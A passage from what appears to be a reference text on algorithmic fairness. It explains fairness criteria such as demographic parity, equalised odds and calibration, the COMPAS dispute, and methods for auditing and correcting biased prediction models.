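In the first row, the model's success rate for female nurses was 9 points higher than for male nurses at the start and 43 points higher at the end. The figures in the second row rose and then fell, but the model had not become fairer in any useful sense, since by round 5 it scored 24.6 per cent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. In another version, the researchers restarted from an earlier copy of the model each time, so that only the generated text carried over. The gap still grew, but less steadily.

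The experiment shows that generated text can widen a gap, at least in a small model with biographies in English, but not that deployed models have become more biased this way. Their developers mix, filter and replace data. Earlier studies cited by Proskurina and colleagues also found that keeping enough human text can prevent or limit the general loss of quality.

Suppose women make up 30 per cent of the lawyers in a set of photographs, and their share in every image generator's output is half their share in its training data. If each new generator trains only on its predecessor's pictures, the share in the output falls from 15 per cent to 7.5 and then 3.75. If half of every new training set consists of the original photographs, the share settles at 20 per cent in the training data and 10 per cent in the output. As with residents' crime reports, independent material keeps the bias from compounding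 but does not remove it.

### Checks for a system in use

One check is to make some decisions at random. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer sent to a random area each day would learn the true rates. An institution can get part of this benefit by choosing a small share of its patrols, inspections or interviews at random and estimating each group's rate from those cases alone. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 20 per cent takes about 200 random patrols in each of two areas, so a department that reserved 10 patrols a month in total would need more than three years. As with random loans, this can also harm the people selected.

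Another check is to collect outcomes that the system did not influence. For crime, researchers can ask a random sample of residents whether they have been victims, which also captures victims who never went to the police. For hiring, the institution can use blind re-assessment, provided the assessors do not see the system's recommendations either. The assessors' judgments need checking too, since 51 per cent of the professionals in the Commission's experiment said they preferred male applicants. For language models, developers can test every new version on a fixed set of cases written by humans before generated text became common.

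Both checks depend on a log that includes the people and areas no one examined. For each person or area, the log should record the system's output and version, the chance of selection, whether anyone looked, and whether the resulting record came from the system, a random check or an outside report. For generated material, the log should name the model that wrote or edited it. An auditor can then count the unexamined cases in each group and correct for unequal attention, as Ensign and colleagues do. The correction works only if every case had some chance of selection, because weighting cannot recover what happened in an area that officers never visited.

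## Choosing a measurable test of fairness

To decide whether a gap between two groups is unfair, an auditor can use a *fairness criterion*, a numerical condition that a system must meet across groups. Researchers have proposed at least 20, which differ mainly in which people they compare. Some compare everyone in each group, while others compare only the people who deserved a favorable decision, or only those who received one. A system that meets one criterion often cannot meet another, so the choice of criterion affects who is protected.

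In the formulas below, *Y* is the label and *Ŷ* is the system's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the system selects. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, A) is the share it selects among members of A whose label is yes.

### Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

*Demographic parity* requires the system to select the same share of each group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B).

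Demographic parity requires a system to select people from each group at the same rate, so it protects a group that the system turns away more often, whatever the reason. An institution can check it as soon as the system starts making decisions, because the test does not depend on who was qualified. For the same reason, an institution could comply by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. This can happen by accident when the institution has little data on one of the groups, and it harms the qualified people whom the system passes over.

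The impact ratio shows how far a system is from parity. If A is the group with the highest selection rate, the ratio for B is P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B) ÷ P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A). Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. In the running example, a model that copies the assessors' labels selects 50 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, so its ratio is 0.6. If it still selected 50 per cent of A, it would have to select at least 40 per cent of B to pass.

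The rule is crude. A lender that approves 98 per cent of applicants in group A and 90 per cent in group B passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses people in B five times as often. An employer that selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other fails, but chance could easily produce that difference. A failed test is a reason to investigate, and an employer can still try to show that its selection method is related to the job.

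The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines may soon lose much of their official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission expected to issue a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, and said that this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) adds that employers would remain liable for neutral policies with unequal effects. Auditors can still calculate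 the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

### Equal true and false positive rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalised odds*, which compares people who have the same label:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, B), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

This makes the true positive rates equal when *y* = 1 and the false positive rates equal when *y* = 0. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

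Equal true positive rates give qualified people the same chance of selection in either group. Equal false positive rates matter most when being selected is harmful, as in a search for fraud, because they protect people who have done nothing wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose a related criterion for a welfare model. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group, not only by the number who had done nothing wrong.

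Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds also gives institutions a reason to collect better information when a lack of it makes their judgements of B inaccurate. But an institution can instead comply by judging A less accurately, which does not help B. Equal opportunity on its own does not limit false positives, so a lender could meet it while making far more bad loans in one group than in the other.

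### Equal precision and calibration

*Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected people whose label is yes. Equal precision, which researchers also call predictive parity, requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, B).

*Calibration* applies the same idea to every score *s*, not only to the final decision:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, B).

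*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration in which the score must also be a correct probability, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 have a yes label. Calibration protects people who rely on the scores, such as judges and lenders, who would otherwise have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the person's group.

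A calibrated model can still have different precision in different groups. Suppose everyone it selects has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. If two-thirds of those selected in group A scored 0.9, but only one-third of those selected in group B did, precision is 80 per cent in A and 70 per cent in B.

A calibrated model can also treat a whole group severely. The model in the earlier example of amplification, which gave everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B 0.4, was perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejected all 1,000 people in B, including the 400 recorded as suitable.

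### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person from another group. For someone in A whose record is *x*, the criterion is

P(*Ŷ*(A) = *y* | *x*, A) = P(*Ŷ*(B) = *y* | *x*, A),

where *Ŷ*(B) is the decision that this person would have received as a member of B. At St George's, Collier changed the sex and race on an application and left everything else alone. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever follows from group membership, such as the district where someone lives.

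The auditor needs a causal model, a diagram with equations showing what affects what. The auditor uses this model and the person's record to estimate the background factors that group membership did not cause. They then switch the person's group, recalculate the features that depend on it, and check whether the decision changes.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group, even though it never uses race. In a simple linear model, adding race solves the problem, because the model can then adjust for the group's preference for red cars.

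The surest way to comply is to use only information that group membership does not affect. This protects people from inherited disadvantages but may leave little useful information. The result also depends on the diagram, and two experts may draw different ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* points out that somebody must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how closely they should resemble the real one. For example, they must decide whether a woman applying to medical school would have taken the same subjects if she had been a man.

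*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than equal selection rates. If the background factors are distributed the same way in groups A and B, and changing a person's group never changes the decision, the system must select the same share of each group. Equal rates alone don't show that a system is counterfactually fair, since an institution could take the best applicants from A and the worst from B. But the objections to equal selection rates also apply to counterfactual fairness.

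### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal precision and equal error rates usually cannot go together. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It has *pN* qualified members, and the system selects TPR × *pN* of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people gives the false positive rate:

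FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a system's precision and true positive rate are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, the system selects 400 of the 500 qualified people and 100 of the 500 unqualified, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In the second, it selects 240 of the 300 qualified people and 60 of the 700 unqualified, a rate of about 8.6 per cent. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 8.6 per cent at the same precision would mean selecting only 171 of its 500 qualified people.

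The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the system makes no false positives, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. (A system that never selects a qualified person is a further exception, but a useless one.)

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Let *s*₁ be the average score of people with a yes label and *s*₀ the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system a group's average score equals its base rate, so *p* = *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀, which rearranges to

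*p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₁).

If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₀ is 0, so the right-hand side is undefined. The proof applies to human judgment as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. With base rates of 50 and 48 per cent in the earlier example, the false positive rates would be 20 and 18.5 per cent, a difference many people would accept.

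### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. Their published counts give these rates:

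| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk score (selection rate) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that precision was similar for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct, and Chouldechova showed that with base rates this far apart, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

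The difference in base rates explains only part of the imbalance, however. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. If precision and true positive rates had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would still have produced a ratio of 1.63. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants multiplies that ratio by 1.38, and the slightly better precision of their predictions multiplies it by 0.85.

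The imbalance matters when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. Under a simple rule that Chouldechova analysed, the difference in average penalty between Black and White defendants who do not reoffend equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk score meant 12 more months in custody, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about 2.6 months longer in custody, on average, than their White counterparts, even if the scores were calibrated.

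The data also wrongly included some reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters should have excluded these people because their two-year follow-up was incomplete. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If those error rates stayed the same, overall precision would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent. Northpointe's argument therefore depends more on the faulty figures than ProPublica's does, though the correction does not show that precision differed between the groups.

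A deeper problem is that both sides treated a new arrest as proof of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested, but not for who commits crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than White ones, some of the gap in base rates reflects policing, and every percentage in the table is open to doubt. They also argue that critics who say fairness reduces predictive accuracy measure it against the same arrests. Neither precision nor the error rates can settle the dispute while arrests are the only evidence.

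### Criteria that take the labels as correct

In the running example, the assessors wrongly recorded 200 of B's 500 qualified applicants as unsuitable. A model that copies their labels perfectly gives these results:

| | A, judged by labels | B, judged by labels | A, judged by real qualifications | B, judged by real qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
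| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model makes no errors when judged by the labels, and it meets equalised odds, equal precision and calibration at once. But it rejects 40 per cent of the people in B who are actually qualified. As with selective labels, evidence about only the people selected would not reveal this.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use this problem to classify fairness criteria. They call a criterion *bias preserving* if every model that reproduces its labels without error meets it, and *bias transforming* otherwise. Of 20 criteria in a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, including equalised odds, equal opportunity, equal precision and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if the model can predict the labels perfectly without using the protected attribute.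 The bias transforming criteria include equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness.

Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the conflict between criteria, but it can be the worst case for historical bias. A developer who improves a model until it satisfies every bias-preserving criterion may only have made it copy the assessors' judgments more accurately.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that trains a model on arrest records, where a label of 0 means only that the police have not caught someone. Equal opportunity then compares how well the model identifies people with arrest records in each group, but does not correct for differences in who gets arrested.

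Wachter and colleagues also describe how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 with a formula that matched each school's grades to its past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results therefore received lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately harmed poorer and ethnic minority pupils. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions, but this left the inequality between schools unchanged.

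The classification depends on which labels the auditor uses. If labels from a blind re-assessment replaced the original ones, a test of equal opportunity would reveal the assessors' errors, as the true positive rates of 100 and 60 per cent show. Testing equalised odds against the original labels is still useful for checking whether the model has added its own errors.

*Conditional demographic parity* lets an institution choose which differences to accept. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some chosen characteristic *C*:

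P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = *c*, A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = *c*, B), for every value *c*.

For instance, a lender might compare only people with similar salaries. Equalised odds is the special case in which *C* is the label. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers could choose a characteristic that makes their system look good, so they want institutions to publish the choice with the results. If salaries reflect discrimination by employers, comparing people with similar salaries treats that discrimination as a valid reason to refuse a loan.

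### Equal selection rates when the labels are in doubt

The case for equal selection rates is strongest when an institution has good reason to think the labels are wrong and has no better ones. Suppose the institution in the running example has 800 places and 1,000 qualified applicants, 500 in each group, so it must reject 200 of them. If it copies the labels, all 200 will come from group B, whereas giving each group 400 places would mean rejecting 100 qualified people from each.

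This assumes that the institution can recognise the extra 100 qualified people in B. If it chose 100 people at random from the 700 whom the assessors had rejected, only about 29 would be qualified. Equal selection rates correct the number of people selected, but the institution still needs good information to identify who is qualified.

The main objection is that the recorded difference may be real. If only 300 people in B were qualified, giving 400 places to each group would mean rejecting 100 qualified people in A and accepting 100 unqualified people in B. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction of the true outcome if that outcome is more common in one group. Wachter and colleagues, who generally prefer bias transforming criteria, accept that equal lending rates could hurt the disadvantaged groups they are meant to help, by leading to loans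 that people cannot repay and so to more bankruptcies.

Equal selection rates can also mislead when groups differ in need. In the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the patients compared and 14.1 per cent of those the cost-based model ranked in the top 3 per cent. Equal selection rates would have reduced their share of the top group to about 12 per cent, whereas ranking by illness raised it to 26.7 per cent. The biased model would have passed the four-fifths rule for Black patients because it selected them at a higher rate than White patients.

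One reply is that a real difference may itself be unjust, like the gap in science grades caused by unequal schooling. That injustice is a good reason for a medical school to make allowances for applicants' schooling or to provide extra teaching. It is a weaker reason for a bank to make a loan that the borrower cannot repay, even if discrimination explains the borrower's low income. The institution has to consider what happens to people after it selects them.

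Equal selection rates can serve as a starting presumption. The institution would then have to explain any large gap, using evidence that did not come from the people who made the labels. Wachter and colleagues describe European courts as working roughly this way, since the courts do not expect perfect parity and allow a gap to be justified.

In the running example, blind re-assessment would show that half of each group was qualified. The base rates would then be equal, and equal precision would no longer conflict with equal error rates. The conflict arose only because the assessors had recorded rates of 50 and 30 per cent. If re-assessment instead confirmed that a smaller share of B was qualified, the institution could defend unequal selection rates, but it would still have to consider whether it should help reduce the difference.

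### Which criterion fits each verb

Clause 6.1 of the Montreal Declaration forbids AI systems to create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination. Equalised odds, measured against the recorded labels, is enough to stop a model from creating or widening a gap in selection rates. A group's selection rate is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is

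(TPR − FPR) × (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ),

where *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the shares of each group with a yes label. TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot be larger than the one in the labels. If the labels show no gap, the model will not show one either.

Equal precision gives no such guarantee. Suppose half of each group has a yes label and precision is 80 per cent in both. A model with a true positive rate of 80 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B selects 50 per cent of A but only 25 per cent of B, creating a gap that is not in the labels. Calibration does not prevent a gap from widening either. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated, but the shares of defendants with higher-risk scores differed by 24 percentage points, while arrest rates differed by 12. That doubling depends on where ProPublica set the cut-off, and the comparison is with later arrests, not the records that Northpointe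 used to build COMPAS.

To show that a system does not reproduce discrimination, an institution needs a criterion that does not treat the old decisions as correct. The choice of criterion depends on how the institution reads the Declaration. On the narrow reading, it must remove only the four points of the earlier 10-point admissions gap that came from unfair marking, so it can test for equal true positive rates, measured against fair, independent assessments. On the broad reading, it must also address the six points that came from unequal schooling, and a test for equal selection rates would measure the whole gap. Counterfactual fairness could support either reading, depending on whether the institution accepts the effect of schooling on grades as a reason for a different decision.

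No single number is therefore enough to satisfy the clause. A reasonable minimum is to report selection rates for every group, test equalised odds against the labels to detect new or wider gaps, and test true positive rates against independent evidence to detect existing ones. The institution should choose these tests and their limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could report only the criterion its system meets.

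### People who belong to more than one group

A system can pass for women and for an ethnic minority while treating minority women badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Majority women | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Minority men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Minority women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The system selects 46 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.92. It selects 40 per cent of minority applicants and 50 per cent of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.8. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for minority women is 0.6, which the two tests miss because the other women and the minority men raise the averages. Combining several kinds of job in one test can hide a failure in the same way.

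Chouldechova and Roth observe that group criteria protect only the "average" member of each group. They describe newer methods that apply a criterion to very many overlapping subgroups, though someone still has to decide which characteristics define them. Small subgroups also limit what an auditor can learn. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, which leaves an average of 25 people in each if 1,000 apply. With 25 applicants, a selection rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The auditor may have to combine several rounds of applications before drawing a conclusion, but should report the counts for small subgroups in the meantime, because omitting them would hide the people the broader tests are most likely to miss.

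## Correcting a prediction model

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) sorts bias mitigation methods by whether they change a model's training data, its training process or its outputs. Developers should first make two larger decisions, whether to build a model at all and which label it should predict, because most of these methods treat the recorded labels as correct.

### Whether to build it, and what it should predict

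An institution should not automate a decision if its only labels are past judgments it has reason to distrust and it cannot get independent evidence. It may lose little by not automating. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes a model for Johnson County, Kansas, that ranked people with a history of mental health problems by their risk of returning to jail. The county wanted to offer help to the 500 at greatest risk. On past data, the people the model picked returned to jail at 4.8 times the average rate. But the model did only 12 per cent better than a list based on each person's bookings in the previous year, which a clerk could draw up and anyone could check.

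Dropping a model does not end discrimination, because people then make the decisions alone. The 1990 study of British medical schools found that human selectors discriminated too. An institution that goes back to its old selection panel still has to measure the panel's selection rates.

If the model is worth building, a better label can achieve more than any later correction, as when Obermeyer and colleagues used illness instead of cost as the label. But better labels are often scarce. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that courts mainly want to know about violent crime, but new arrests for violence are rare. A developer has to choose between a few meaningful records and many less meaningful ones, such as arrests for any offence. Often nobody has recorded a better outcome, so the developer has to work with the old label.

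### Repairing the records

Chouldechova and Roth argue that when data cannot show how a bias arose, anyone correcting it must state their assumptions about its cause. In the running example, half of each group is qualified, but the assessors recorded only 300 of B's 500 qualified applicants as suitable. A model given each person's group and the result of a perfect test of qualifications gives qualified people a score of 1.00 in A and 0.60 in B.

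Suppose a blind re-assessment of 100 of B's rejected files shows that the assessors missed about 40 per cent of B's qualified applicants. Dividing B's scores by 0.6 brings them back to 1.00. This corrects the model without identifying which 200 people the assessors misjudged.

This correction works only if the assessors accepted nobody who was unqualified, and missed qualified people in B at the same rate whatever else was on their forms. If they were harsher on people from one district, a single factor corrects some scores too much and others too little. The sample of 100 is also small, so the true share missed could be between about 32 and 47 per cent.

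When the fault is a shortage of examples, the developer can collect more or create them. Wang and colleagues created answers for California's science test, where few English learners had full marks. A language model rewrote other pupils' full-mark answers in the style of real answers by English learners, and a second model discarded the results that looked artificial. The new answers reduced bias about as much as extra real ones did. They also trained the marking model to give full marks to good answers in imperfect English, which may help if the human markers were prejudiced. But the method relies on the rewriting preserving the scientific content.

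### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label).

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the running example, half the applicants belong to A, 40 per cent of all applicants have the label "suitable", and 25 per cent belong to A and have that label. The weight for A's suitable applicants is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8.

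| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suitable | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| A, unsuitable | 500 | 1.2 | 600 |
| B, suitable | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, unsuitable | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Both groups now appear to be 40 per cent suitable, but the true figure is 50 per cent in each. Reweighting has made the rates equal by lowering A's, which was correct, and raising B's only halfway to the true figure. The method cannot do better because it keeps the overall share of suitable applicants fixed and gives B's 200 wrongly rejected applicants the same weight as the 500 whom the assessors rejected correctly.

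Equal totals in the data do not guarantee equal decisions either. In the earlier version of the example with two districts, the model was given district but not group, and it scored qualified people 0.92 in North and 0.68 in South. Reweighting raises the South score to 0.74 but leaves the North score at 0.92, so if there are 500 places, they all still go to North.

Kamiran and Calders also tested relabelling, which changes the labels of borderline cases until the groups' acceptance rates match. Here it would mark 100 rejected people in B as suitable and 100 accepted people in A as unsuitable. Even if all 100 people from B were suitable, the records would contain as many errors as before, because each correction in B would add a mistake in A.

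These methods can still shrink a gap with little loss of accuracy. On American census data, a decision tree predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, with a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders duplicated some borderline records and removed others, which cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. Reweighting is simple and works with most training methods, and Amsterdam chose it for its welfare fraud model. But *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighted models often kept a substantial gap in tests.

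### Training under a constraint

Agarwal and colleagues instead build the fairness criterion into training. Ordinary training gives the model a penalty of 1 for each mistake and none for a correct answer. Their method adjusts these penalties. If the criterion is equal selection rates, the method trains a model and measures the gap between the groups' rates. If the model selects too many people from A, the method adds to the penalty for each person selected from A, subtracts from it for each person selected from B, and trains again. It repeats this, raising the penalty most where the model breaks the criterion most, until further rounds would change little.

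The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. On average the collection keeps the gap within the chosen limit, but two people with identical records can get different answers by chance. A simpler version, called grid search, tries a range of penalties and lets the developer choose one model, but is practical only with a few groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns that with grid search the difference between two groups can be twice the limit the developer sets. A limit of 2 percentage points therefore allows a gap of up to 4.

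Selecting a person with score *s* carries an expected loss of 1 − *s*, plus any charge *δ*, and rejecting that person carries an expected loss of *s*. The model should therefore select anyone whose score is above (1 + *δ*)/2. With a charge of 0.1 for A and a discount of 0.1 for B, the thresholds are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. If the model sees only the district, it applies the average charge for the people who live there, which gives thresholds of 0.53 in North and 0.47 in South. Because the correction then works through the proxy, it helps members of A who live in South and counts against members of B who live in North.

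*Adversarial training* pursues the same aim with two models. One predicts the label, and the other predicts each person's group from the first one's score. The developer trains them in turn, adjusting the first to predict labels accurately and to increase the second's errors. If no model could predict the group from the scores, both groups would have the same distribution of scores, and any threshold would select them at equal rates. To aim for equalised odds, the developer also gives the second model the recorded label, so that the scores help it only if they differ between groups among people with the same label. The second model may fail only because it is weak, which a tester can check by training a new, stronger one on the final scores.

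Both methods require data on people's groups during training but not when the system makes decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' method cannot enforce equal precision or calibration. It was also designed for yes/no decisions and is usually applied with one criterion at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) aims to remove these last two limits. Neither method corrects the labels, so a model trained to satisfy equalised odds can still reproduce the assessors' errors.

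### Separate thresholds

The last option is to leave the model alone and change how the institution turns scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a different threshold for each group so that error rates match. When qualified people score 1.00 in group A and 0.60 in group B, a single threshold of 0.7 selects every qualified person in A and nobody in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.5 selects every qualified person in both groups.

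Rodolfa and colleagues used a version for programmes that have a fixed number of places and should give people in need the same chance of help whatever their group. Their method ranks each group separately on past data. For each person on a list, it calculates the share of that group's people in need who would get help if the programme took everyone down to that person. It then merges the lists in order of that share, lowest first, and fills the places from the top. The number of places each group receives becomes its quota for the next round, when the outcomes are not yet known.

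Separate thresholds are quick to apply and work with a model that the institution bought and cannot retrain. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the thresholds removed the measured gap almost completely, though sometimes with more errors than constrained training. They also go out of date as applicants change, and they are unreliable for small groups. Rodolfa and colleagues found a similar problem with small groups when they chose the best model for each group separately. The results were erratic for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 per cent of the Johnson County data, probably because a model could score well on so few people by luck.

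### When using the group is itself unlawful

Separate thresholds require the institution to know each applicant's group and treat it as a reason for the decision, which may be direct discrimination.

| Method | Group needed in training | Group needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| New label | No, only for testing | No |
| Reweighting or relabelling | Yes | No |
| Constraint or adversary | Yes | No |
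| Separate thresholds | Yes, to set them | Yes |

Since 1991, American law has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, although men had more accidents. Kamiran and Calders therefore rule out using the protected attribute for predictions, adding that it would be contradictory to use it in a decision that is not supposed to depend on it. Rodolfa and colleagues left the legal implications of their approach to future work.

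Using the attribute only in training is safer, because the finished model applies one rule to everybody. It can still be challenged, since the developer chose that rule for its effect on particular groups. Dividing B's scores by 0.6 after re-assessment has the same problem as separate thresholds, which the developer can avoid by correcting the training labels instead.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

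A developer can also avoid group-specific decisions by comparing many models of about equal accuracy and choosing the one with the smallest gap. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a model a *less discriminatory algorithm*. The idea comes from American disparate impact law, which deals with what this reference calls indirect discrimination. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, a firm can justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a business need. The complainant can then answer that another practice would meet that need equally well with less harm.

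Such alternatives can exist because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, not on who is affected. In the running example, a model that matches 90 per cent of the recorded labels makes 200 errors. Two such models could both select the 500 people in A labelled suitable and make all their errors in B. If one rejects 200 people labelled suitable, it selects only 100 people in B, and the impact ratio is 0.2. If the other accepts 200 people labelled unsuitable, it selects 500 people in B, and the ratio is 1. Real features do not allow every combination of errors, but models that differ in their method, settings or random starting point do make different mistakes. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this predictive multiplicity.

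Because a firm has this range of models to choose from, it is unclear how long it must keep looking for a less discriminatory one. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), some courts have required defendants to make a "reasonable search". *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule under which the firm keeps training models as long as it expects the next ones to reduce the disparity enough to be worth the effort. The firm uses statistics to show when it has searched enough.

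A search for a fairer model can fail because all the candidates share the same bias. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many kinds of model for Johnson County, and every one identified white people in need more reliably than other people in need. Choosing the best of these would not have been enough, so a search has to include models trained under a fairness constraint. The developer also has to test the chosen model on fresh data, because the smallest gap among hundreds of models is partly due to chance.

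### What fairness costs in accuracy

Adding a fairness constraint can lower a model's best possible fit to its training labels or leave it unchanged, but can't improve it. The size of any loss has to be measured. The first corrections often reduce accuracy only slightly, because they change the most doubtful cases, where the model was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Agarwal and colleagues tested several methods on four datasets and found that almost all of them reduced the gap between groups substantially with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on Dutch census data.

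Rodolfa and colleagues studied programmes closer to real use: the Johnson County model, housing inspections in San José, school dropout in El Salvador and appeals for classroom funding on an American website. Before correction, the models reached people in need at a rate at least 50 per cent higher in the favoured group than in the other group, and as much as 250 per cent higher in El Salvador. Separate thresholds removed most of this gap and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point, or at most five people for Johnson County's 500 places.

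These results are good evidence about programmes that offer help to a small share of candidates. Many people just below the cut-off are also in need, so selecting some of them instead reduces accuracy only slightly. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy when there are more places, or when the features predict much worse for one group.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found a much larger loss of accuracy in the COMPAS data. They used grid search to produce models with ever smaller racial gaps in the share of people rated low risk. In the model with almost no gap, accuracy was 30.9 per cent lower for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent lower for everyone else, apparently measured against COMPAS's own ratings. They then compared the models with records of who went on to reoffend. The standard model had wrongly rated 90 people as high risk and 231 as low risk, a total of 321 errors.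 The fairest model made 424 errors, wrongly rating only 3 people as high risk but 421 as low risk. The fall from 90 to 3 suggests that the gap closed largely because the fairest model rated very few people as high risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this need not be a real cost, given their doubts about arrest records. The running example shows why they have a point:

| Model | Selected in A and B | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against real qualifications |
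|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 500 and 300 | 100% | 90% |
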